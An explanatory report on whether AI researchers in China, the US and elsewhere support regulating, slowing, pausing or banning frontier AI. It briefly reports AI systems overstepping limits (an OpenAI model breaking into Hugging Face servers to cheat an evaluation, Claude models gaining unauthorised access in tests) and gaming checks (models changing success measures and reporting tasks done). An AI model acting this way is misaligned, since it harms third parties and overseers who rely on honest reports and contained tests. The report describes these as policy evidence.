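# What AI researchers in China, the United States and elsewhere think about regulating AI and pausing its development

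## What researchers are asked, and who counts as an AI researcher

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far governments should control their work. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the effort to build the next ones. Since 2023 some researchers have called for a halt to that effort. Some would accept rules as long as the work continues, and others want the world to have a way to slow or stop it if needed. This report examines whether AI researchers want governments to regulate their field or slow it down, and whether their views differ by country.

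The country where researchers work matters mainly because of China. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage in AI. That belief would have less support if researchers in China wanted restraint about as much as American researchers do, although researchers don't set policy in either country. The available studies used different questions and covered different groups of people, so their percentages can't safely be compared without checking how each question was worded and who answered it.

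### The policies

Regulation means binding rules on how people build, test, release or use AI, such as laws that require companies to report dangerous incidents or to let outsiders audit their models. Neither requirement has to slow research.

A slowdown, which many people in the industry call pacing, is a deliberate reduction in the rate at which frontier AI advances. One possible form is a limit on how fast companies may increase the computing power they use to train new models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quotes OpenAI on this idea. Supporters of a slowdown often don't specify its form. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, noted that *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, did not define the mechanisms for slowing down.

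A pause halts a defined kind of AI development for a set time or until some condition is met. In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for a pause of at least six months. The pause would have covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

A prohibition is a ban on building a kind of system, with no fixed end date. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". A pause can also last until a condition is met, so the two are hard to tell apart, and people who agree on the substance disagree about what to call it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell signed the statement but called it "not a ban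 or even a moratorium in the usual sense" in a comment included in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, so he might well say no to a pollster who asked whether he supports a "ban".

The term "red line" has two meanings. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) told their interviewees that it is a limit which, once crossed, "should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, uses the term for "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on uses and behaviours, such as the European Union's existing ban on public social scoring. Someone could support the European ban, which doesn't restrict building models, and still object to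 a red line at the point where AI systems do most AI research, because the response to crossing it could be a pause in development.

Support for any of these policies can also be conditional. A researcher may back a pause only if other countries join, so their answer will depend on whether the question mentions that condition.

A researcher can consistently favour regulation and oppose a slowdown, a pause or a ban. Field and colleagues interviewed a research scientist at a nonprofit, Participant 25, who said, "I'd rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines". Participant 25 wanted visibility so that people could make informed decisions as the technology develops. Mandatory reporting is a form of regulation, but a slowdown, a pause or a ban would make the decision before the reports could inform it. A researcher who thinks this way therefore has grounds to reject all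 three, though Participant 25 was speaking only of red lines.

Opposing a ban while accepting some regulation is common in at least one survey. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had written AI papers. It asked what governments should do about hypothetical AI systems that can feel and perceive. Each respondent saw a random half of fourteen statements about policy, risks and benefits. Of those who saw the relevant statement, 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems, and 66% rejected an outright ban. If both figures hold for researchers in general, at least 44% of them hold both positions, so counting opponents of a ban as opponents of regulation would misclassify many of them. Respondents split 41% to 40% on whether to regulate immediately. Systems that can feel are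 a side issue in the debate over the pace of AI development, and these figures do not show how many researchers would oppose a pause on frontier AI.

### The researchers

Broadly, an AI researcher is anyone who publishes AI research or does it for a company, university or institute. No register of these people exists, so investigators have looked in different places for the names and addresses they need for a survey.

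Surveys most often find AI researchers through the author lists of the big AI conferences, where much of the field's peer-reviewed work appears. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed people who had published in the previous year at any of five such conferences or in one leading journal. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, they wrote to around 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 answered. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, used two conferences in 2019 and got 524 replies from 3,030 invitations. This method is clear and repeatable, but it favours people whose job is to publish and excludes company staff whose employers keep their work private. Among Zhang and colleagues' respondents, 80% worked in academia and 35% in industry, including some who worked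 in both.

A broader definition of "AI researcher" includes people who post AI-related preprints, which are papers put online without waiting for peer review. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 43,325 AI-related papers from the preprint server arXiv, found 165,226 authors, emailed 99,516 of them and analysed 4,260 answers. They chose arXiv partly because researchers in firms and the public sector use it, but 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The sample also included scientists in other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. When asked how far their job involved AI, 32 respondents answered "not at all".

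Employees of frontier companies are a much smaller group with more direct influence on what gets built. People use the word "researcher" loosely for them, as in coverage of *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) uses "researchers" in its headline, but its text describes the signatories as 1,134 people who work at companies building frontier models. A GitHub user's copy of the signatory list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), includes many research scientists and several company founders, but also a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

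A worse problem for comparing countries is that this population leaves out everyone who works at a Chinese company. Field and colleagues restrict the term "frontier AI company" to xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which are American or American-owned.

The populations overlap, since a Google DeepMind scientist with a recent conference paper and a preprint belongs to all of them, but they can still give different answers. Field and colleagues found that staff at the companies discussed self-improving AI regularly and with their managers' encouragement, while academics tended to be suspicious of the subject. A poll of conference authors and a poll of company staff could therefore produce different results about a slowdown even if both were accurate.

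### The countries

A Chinese citizen who earned an undergraduate degree in Beijing and then took a job in California counts as an American researcher by country of work, but as a Chinese researcher by nationality or country of undergraduate degree.

Many AI researchers study in one region and work in another. Among Zhang and colleagues' respondents, 39% had taken their first degree in Asia but only 12% worked there, while 27% had taken theirs in North America and 54% worked there. So few worked in China that Zhang and colleagues dropped that group from their main comparison of trust in the American and Chinese militaries. They also report that respondents with a Chinese first degree trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more than those with an American one did. Since few respondents worked in China, that result probably describes mostly emigrants and is not good evidence of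 what researchers in China think.

O'Donovan and colleagues grouped respondents by the country they worked in. Of those who named one, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. The Chinese share is about 300 people, all of whom could answer a survey in English. Grace and colleagues compared regions by where respondents had studied as undergraduates, so their "Asia" and O'Donovan and colleagues' "China" differ in how people were assigned to them as well as in the area they cover.

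Grouping researchers by country of work suits questions about policy, because that country's rules apply to them. The country of a researcher's first degree is a better indicator of upbringing, and investigators can often look it up online, as Zhang and colleagues did. Nationality is harder for outsiders to establish, and descriptions of origin can be vague. For example, Field and colleagues call one interviewee "a professor from China", which doesn't establish the professor's nationality or the location of their university.

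### Surveys, interviews and signed statements

A survey's estimate of what share of a population holds a view suffers from non-response bias if the people who reply differ in their opinions from those who do not. This is a concern when most people ignore the invitation. About 15% of those whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started their survey. AI Impacts gives a rate of 4% for the same survey, which matches the number whose answers were analysed.

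Question wording can affect survey results as much as sampling does. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two questions are nearly equivalent. That gap is a reason not to assume that "Should progress be slower?" and "Should there be a pause?" measure the same opinion.

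Researchers can explain their reasons more fully in interviews than in tick-box surveys. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and spoke with the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found ten of the 25 through professional contacts and earlier participants' recommendations, and they draw no conclusions about consensus in the field. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but this doesn't mean that 80% of all AI researchers hold that view. Several participants doubted red lines, for different reasons. Participant 24 thought that the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it matches the underlying danger. Participant 5 expected verification to be "a nightmare". Participant 4 feared that developers would reach the line, find that little had changed, and have given up useful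 progress for nothing. Better measurement might persuade Participant 24, and inspections might persuade Participant 5, while Participant 4 would want rules that change with the technology.

A signed statement shows who is willing to put their name to a text. It is useful to know that an OpenAI chief scientist and an Anthropic chief executive both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and an anonymous survey could not have identified them as supporters. But a statement cannot show how common its position is, because nobody counts the people who decline to sign. Someone's name may be missing because they disagreed, were cautious about their employer, or never saw the text.

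A statement's text shows only the minimum its signers agree on. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* "don't want a pause". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes another signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, going well beyond its wording: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down". The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that not all signatories fully agreed with the institute, and that someone had maliciously added false names before the official release. Totals can also mislead. The superintelligence statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and most of its signers may have no connection with AI research.

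### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

Scientists from China and the West have met five times since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the meetings by place and year. They are part of the same series of events as the open letters.

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute's pause letter
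- October 2023: IDAIS-Oxford
- March 2024: IDAIS-Beijing, the subject of *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024)
- Later in 2024: IDAIS-Venice
- 2025: IDAIS-Shanghai
- 22 September 2025: the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, with the end of 2026 as its deadline for an international agreement
- 22 October 2025: the Statement on Superintelligence, on the date of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)
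- By early June 2026: IDAIS-London
- 28 July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier*
- 3 September 2026: the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)
- 9 September 2026: Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), on company researchers who want outside restraint
- September 2026: a paper by company, university and policy researchers, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

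## The case for continued development with rules on risky systems

Some AI researchers want governments to restrict dangerous AI systems without slowing the whole field. They argue that AI brings large benefits, which a slowdown would delay. They also think that most harm comes from particular uses or unsafe systems, so rules should target those. They doubt that anyone could enforce a general slowdown, or they expect it would favour whoever was ahead when it began.

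### The Hong Kong forum

Senior Chinese AI figures argued for continued development with rules on risky systems on 2 December 2026 at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology ran with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, had published essays about the speed of AI development. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. Altman wrote that OpenAI had also slowed its internal work, "at a real competitive cost".

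*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises how the South China Morning Post covered the response in Hong Kong on 3 December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, a computer scientist who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He opposed restrictions that hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another", and would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

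Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests. He described AI as an engineering system that humans build and can therefore control. His model was civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and he called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

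The panel's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, was more cautious. He warned that companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. He didn't endorse a slowdown, but his warning is a problem for Gao's proposal, because a regulator can't restrict systems that exceed their design limits without a way to identify them.

Much of the discussion was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with it, so they disagreed with Amodei and Altman mainly about the remedy.

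These remarks show what a few well-placed people think. Of the three, Gao is most clearly an AI researcher, since Gong runs a strategy institute and Xue studies public policy. The forum also covered much more than this argument. Legal Daily's *2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (2026), a reprint from the People's Daily, lists two high-level dialogues and four themed sessions, on subjects including education and child welfare. Xie's *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes Harry Shum, who chairs the host university's council, on the need to turn broad principles into clear laws, responsibilities and working standards. Neither report mentions the dispute over a slowdown.

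### Benefits and the cost of delay

Gao's priority makes sense if faster development brings people benefits sooner. Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* summarises a panel, including Gong, that expected AI to contribute $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with China capturing about a quarter of it. Gong explained that China's national plan favours wide adoption over building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The plan's targets for AI agents are 70% penetration by 2027 and over 90% by 2030.

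An advocate of a slowdown can accept all of this and reply that most of these gains would come from spreading technology that already exists. Factories and hospitals could still adopt current models under a limit on training the next frontier models. The loss from delay would then be only the extra benefit that more capable models would have brought during the slowdown. That loss could still be large, for example if a better model would have found a treatment sooner, but it is much smaller than the total value of AI, and the $15 trillion forecast doesn't separate the extra benefit from the total.

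### AI as a normal technology

The best-known researchers in the United States with a related view are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They mean "normal" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

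Their prediction depends on how long an invention takes to change how people live. In slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separated this process into steps. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model. A company builds a product on it, such as a code editor. Some people adopt the product early, and habits and organisations adapt only later. He stressed that the gap between models and products is big, and that we can't judge whether products are useful from evaluations of the model they are based on.

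If AI spreads this slowly, governments have time to see how people use it and write rules for those uses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that on this view the most important risks include mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and the decline of the free press. People and organisations cause such harms by using AI to pursue their own interests, and AI amplifies society's existing weaknesses. A law on surveillance addresses the cause directly, whereas a limit on training new models would leave existing surveillance systems running.

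According to the legal website Jotwell's review of the essay, they object to what they see as overly aggressive AI safety laws, such as the frontier AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, but not to regulation in general. The reviewer says their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation or job losses.

Slow adoption also weakens the argument that delay would be harmful. If products and habits lag years behind models, the public would lose little if the next model arrived a few months late. Supporters of the normal-technology view therefore have better grounds for arguing that a slowdown is unnecessary than for arguing that the public would lose a lot from it.

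Critics reply that AI may not stay normal. *AI is not normal technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay it answers is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That might explain why people read the essay, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. Recent accidents are a better objection because they happened before anyone had put a product to use.

### Harms that occur before use

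In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) describes the break-in as autonomous. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In all these cases the damage came from testing, so a law that applied only once customers were using the model would have come too late.

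This is strong evidence against regulating uses alone. It is weaker evidence for a general slowdown, because a government could instead require companies to isolate models during tests. An Economic Observer column republished as Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a title that means "When AI begins to build itself", contains a detailed plan of this kind. It sorts self-improving AI into five levels:

- AI that gives ordinary help with research would need no extra limits.
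- AI that optimises towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation, and developers would keep logs.
- AI that proposes its own hypotheses or changes its own structure would have restricted access to resources and would undergo external testing.
- AI that does most of the research and development would need a special licence and continuous audits.
- Fully self-improving AI would be off limits without supervision, and every experiment would need the highest safeguards and a joint international evaluation.

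The columnist would also stop any one system from controlling the whole cycle of proposing, testing and approving changes, and would require human approval for major changes at deployment. This proposal is much more specific than Gao's remarks and covers development as well as use. But it could slow frontier research considerably. If AI already does much of the work of building new models, the leading projects would need licences and audits, and the most ambitious might have to wait for an international evaluation. Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals could also slow research this much if regulators read it broadly.

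Rules on risky systems also need tests that the systems can't fool. Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University, works on making self-improving AI safe. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* ("When AI starts upgrading itself, how can humans keep hold of the steering wheel?"), he said that AI in his experiments sometimes changed the measure of success and then reported the task as finished. Ma still regards AI as a tool and thinks that talk of AI doom is exaggerated. He wants safety to advance along with capability, and developers to build it in when they train the underlying model. An advocate of slowing down could agree and add that, when safety methods fall behind, developers can keep the two together only by delaying the next gain in capability.

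### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. Defenders of these models worry that safety rules will end up banning or restricting them. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) summarises *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter of 24 July 2026 that Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI joined later.

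The signers argue that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe, because outsiders can't detect some of its failures, attackers can still breach it, and relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also argue that public weights let many researchers study a model's behaviour, look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in fits part of this argument, since a leading company's own model did the damage during an evaluation, without any member of the public misusing a downloaded model.

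The argument gives researchers reasons to want open weights, but the signatures come from companies and don't show how many researchers agree. Many of the signers also have a commercial interest in the outcome. People can also support open weights without opposing slower development of frontier AI. OpenAI signed this letter, and its chief scientist signed the company employees' statement on pacing four days after the letter's date.

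Anthropic didn't sign. In its reply three days later, Amodei warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks and that authoritarian governments could build models more powerful than American ones. He also wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Misuse is a problem for anyone who wants both open weights and rules on uses. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can monitor customers and cut them off. A company that releases a model's weights can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, so the government would have to find the person who misused it. Defenders of open weights can answer that police pursue users of other dangerous tools in the same way, though that is less reassuring for a biological attack, because people would already have died by the time anyone was punished.

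### Enforcement and the charge of containment

Open-weight models also make a slowdown harder to enforce. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) cites a Hugging Face report that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on its platform, more than the American share. A slowdown that bound only American companies would leave users free to switch to Chinese models.

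Supporters of a slowdown admit that an international agreement would be difficult. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued for a temporary pause or slowdown in frontier AI, but said that verification would be harder than in traditional arms control (DigiconAsia, *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?*, 2026). Before the American and Chinese presidents met in September, Forlini reported that neither seemed interested in a slowdown (*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026).

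Many Chinese commentators went further and said that American executives wanted a slowdown to contain China. They had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei argued in an essay on 12 September that leading companies must slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the same essay urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Chen, citing Reuters, adds that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China.

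Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Its reporters then collected similar opinions from Chinese experts. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), telecom industry analyst Ma Jihua said that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leaders were trying to turn a short-term advantage into lasting barriers for others.

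None of the experts in these articles is identified as an AI researcher. Apart from Ma Jihua and Zhang, they include two international trade specialists (Li Yong and Zhou Mi), an American studies scholar (Xin Qiang), a national security researcher (Liang Huaixin), and two researchers at policy and social science institutes (Liu Dian and Wang Peng). Their statements are evidence of how Chinese policy analysts selected by a state newspaper interpreted the proposal. Ma Xingjun, who does build AI systems, gave a more technical explanation that same month. He thought companies feared both spending heavily without getting the results they wanted and losing control of powerful agents that could then launch cyberattacks. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reports that several AI experts in mainland China and Hong Kong even endorsed the 2023 pause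 letter.

The critics also pointed to Anthropic's possible commercial motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before its June proposal. A commercial motive is a reason to check Anthropic's claims carefully, but it doesn't show that the danger is unreal. Anthropic's own account of its six-week delay also contradicts Ma Jihua's prediction that no company would actually slow down.

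The containment argument is stronger against chip controls than against a slowdown. A leader that slows down gives its rivals time to catch up, unless they slow down too or someone restricts their supplies, as Amodei proposed. An advocate of a slowdown could therefore answer the containment argument by dropping chip controls from the proposal. That might help with Chinese labs. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Asia Society found that export controls and trade blacklists were the main grievance among people it spoke to in China's AI sector. Several argued that limits on computing power can themselves undermine safety. But without the controls, Amodei would lose the protection against a Chinese lead that made a slowdown acceptable to him.

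Researchers disagree about how much that lead matters. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and great powers, wrote in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, that more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies took a long time to spread. Electricity transformed armies over decades, mostly through communication, transport and logistics. If AI follows that pattern, a country could slow its AI development for some months without a military disaster. Ding accepts that recursive self-improvement could make AI different.

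Gong's proposals in Hong Kong could make enforcement a little easier. After the September summit, China and the United States announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, although the status of both is unclear. Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. He opposes a slowdown, but a treaty to slow AI would need the same definitions.

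### Firm and minimal regulation

People who reject a slowdown disagree about how much regulation should replace it. Gong wants strict safety requirements and compulsory incident reports. The Economic Observer columnist would add licences and audits. Liu Dian complained to Global Times that safety tests, outside audits and compliance costs favour established companies over newcomers. His complaint applies to much of what Gong and the columnist want, even without a slowdown.

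Politicians and executives state the minimal version most clearly. Qi reports that Mike Johnson, the US House Speaker, said AI companies can regulate themselves. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor fall between the two versions because they oppose aggressive laws on frontier AI but not laws on present harms. Gao is hard to place without knowing how many systems he would restrict.

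The firm version is closer to a slowdown than Gong's comparison with aviation suggests. Aviation authorities must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, which can take years, and they can ground it afterwards. Faisal reports that Amodei's November proposals included a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies deploy new AI capabilities, and a US safety body with the power to block unsafe jumps. Both resemble aviation certification more than a pace set by the market. Amodei also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, as Kanchwala reports, and aviation has no obvious equivalent.

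## The case for a pause or a ban

Aviation authorities can certify an airliner because engineers know what makes one safe. Researchers who want a pause or a ban think nobody knows this about superintelligence, so a regulator would have no basis for certifying it. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers may soon build AI systems that people can't control.
2. Nobody has a method that would make such systems safe.
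3. If one of these systems caused a catastrophe, people might be unable to reverse it.
4. Developers should therefore stop before building one, and continue only after someone has shown that it would be safe.

Supporters differ on how soon this could happen. In the press release for the 2025 superintelligence statement, Hardin wrote that leading experts expect such systems in less than ten years. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice said they expected AI to match and surpass human intelligence in the coming decades, and that many experts thought this was imminent. If superintelligence is decades away, halting all frontier training now would be premature, though a ban on superintelligence alone would restrict developers little until they came close to building it.

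The evidence that developers lack control has become more specific since 2023, when signers of the pause letter only asserted that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control the newest models. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* includes a July 2025 statement from Shanghai, whose signers wrote that some current systems already show a "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Current control methods are therefore imperfect, but better ones might work on stronger models. Supporters of a halt reply that developers should prove this before going ahead.

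People who accept the danger can still disagree about its urgency. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, rated loss of control over AI a medium-to-low priority. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, the academy considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. The director of the academy's AI institute, Wei Kai, had signed the Shanghai statement four months earlier.

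The case for stopping also depends on whether safety researchers could make good use of the extra time. That is uncertain, because some problems may appear only in more capable models. Many people have accepted the danger without asking for a halt. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published two months after the pause letter, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, and their companies went on building frontier models.

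### What each text would stop

The 2023 letter called for a public and verifiable pause by all key developers on training models stronger than GPT-4. If the labs didn't act quickly, it said governments should impose a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute explained that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue.

The letter called for labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter called for a pause of at least six months but included no plan for what should happen if the protocols weren't ready by then.

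No such pause took place. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded that the letter "had no impact on the pace of the industry". Companies have since trained models much stronger than GPT-4, so the letter is now useful mainly as a record of who was willing to ask for a pause.

The October 2025 statement would prohibit only the development of superintelligence, until there was both a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Companies could still train models far beyond GPT-4 as long as they didn't develop superintelligence. A researcher could therefore support the 2025 statement but oppose a pause on all frontier training, while another might accept a six-month pause but reject a ban that could last for decades.

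The organisers have defined superintelligence in two ways. The Future of Life Institute's note on the statement refers to "essentially all cognitive tasks", but Hardin's press release refers only to "most cognitive tasks", a threshold that developers would reach sooner. It is also unclear when "development" begins. Several companies say that superintelligence is their goal, so a broad reading could cover much of their current research, while a narrow one would cover only the final step, which people might not recognise in advance.

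### Who signed

The table groups prominent AI researchers and developers by where they work. The 2023 names come from the Future of Life Institute's selection of well-known signers, and the 2025 names are those that the organisers and the press publicised.

| Place of work | March 2023 pause letter | October 2025 superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|
| China | Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (both Tsinghua University), Peng Zhang (company executive) |
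| North America | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Andrew Barto (Massachusetts), Bart Selman (Cornell), Gary Marcus (New York University) | Geoffrey Hinton (Toronto), Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
| Europe | Michael Osborne (Oxford), Hector Geffner (Aachen), Luc Steels and Marco Dorigo (both Brussels), Raja Chatila (Sorbonne) | None publicised |
| Elsewhere | Brendan McCane (Otago, New Zealand) | None publicised |

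Zeng is the only person from mainland China in the institute's 2023 selection, although other Chinese experts endorsed the letter at the time. The Chinese signatories named in 2025 are more influential in the field. Yao has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that both Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, had signed.

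The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Peng Zhang among the company executives who signed. He is probably the Zhang Peng who signed an earlier scientists' statement as founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of advanced models now called Z.AI. The organisers said researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed, but didn't name them.

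The organisers of the 2025 statement mostly publicised the signatures of celebrities, politicians and a few very famous scientists, so the gaps for 2025 don't mean that researchers in Europe and elsewhere refused to sign. The Future of Life Institute's totals, 31,810 signatures for the 2023 letter and as many as 134,015 for the 2025 statement, count researchers and the public together.

### Zeng Yi's argument

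Zeng made the fullest recent case for slowing down from inside a Chinese state institute. He works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and is among the leaders of China's AI safety association. China Daily published his February interview with Peng Fei, a People's Daily commentator, as *Superintelligence development* (2026). The editors' introduction mentioned the call for a prohibition and said Zeng's views weren't necessarily the newspaper's.

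Zeng distinguished superintelligence from artificial general intelligence, which he described as a tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has broad uses. Superintelligence, he said, would surpass people in every respect and resemble a living thing, with a consciousness of its own and thoughts that people often couldn't follow. It might turn out "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent", and this uncertainty worries him. He also said it could be dangerous without any malice, because with its abilities, even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could be catastrophic.

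The argument doesn't need the claim about consciousness. An unconscious system with the wrong goals and enough ability could do the same damage.

Zeng thinks developers can deal with familiar problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking a model, repairing its defences and evaluating it. But he expects reinforcement learning from human feedback to fail for superintelligence. In this method, people judge a model's answers, and developers train it to give answers that people prefer. Zeng didn't explain in detail why it would fail, but his description suggests it would fail because people can't reliably judge reasoning that they don't understand.

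Although he worries about control, he hopes the solution is for superintelligence to develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism instead of only following rules that people impose. Such a system might behave well in situations that no rule covers. It might also overrule people whenever its moral judgment differed from theirs, and nobody may be able to tell real altruism from a good imitation. The 2025 statement asks for superintelligence that people can control, and a system that acts on its own morality might not meet that condition.

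Zeng's policy proposals were milder than his description of the danger. He wanted developers to put safety first, and not to weaken safeguards out of fear that they would make a model less capable. He argued that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would require cooperation. He therefore wanted an effective international institution, and said that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development. He concluded that "it is better to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster for quick results. He didn't say how long a slowdown should last or whether he supported the 2025 prohibition.

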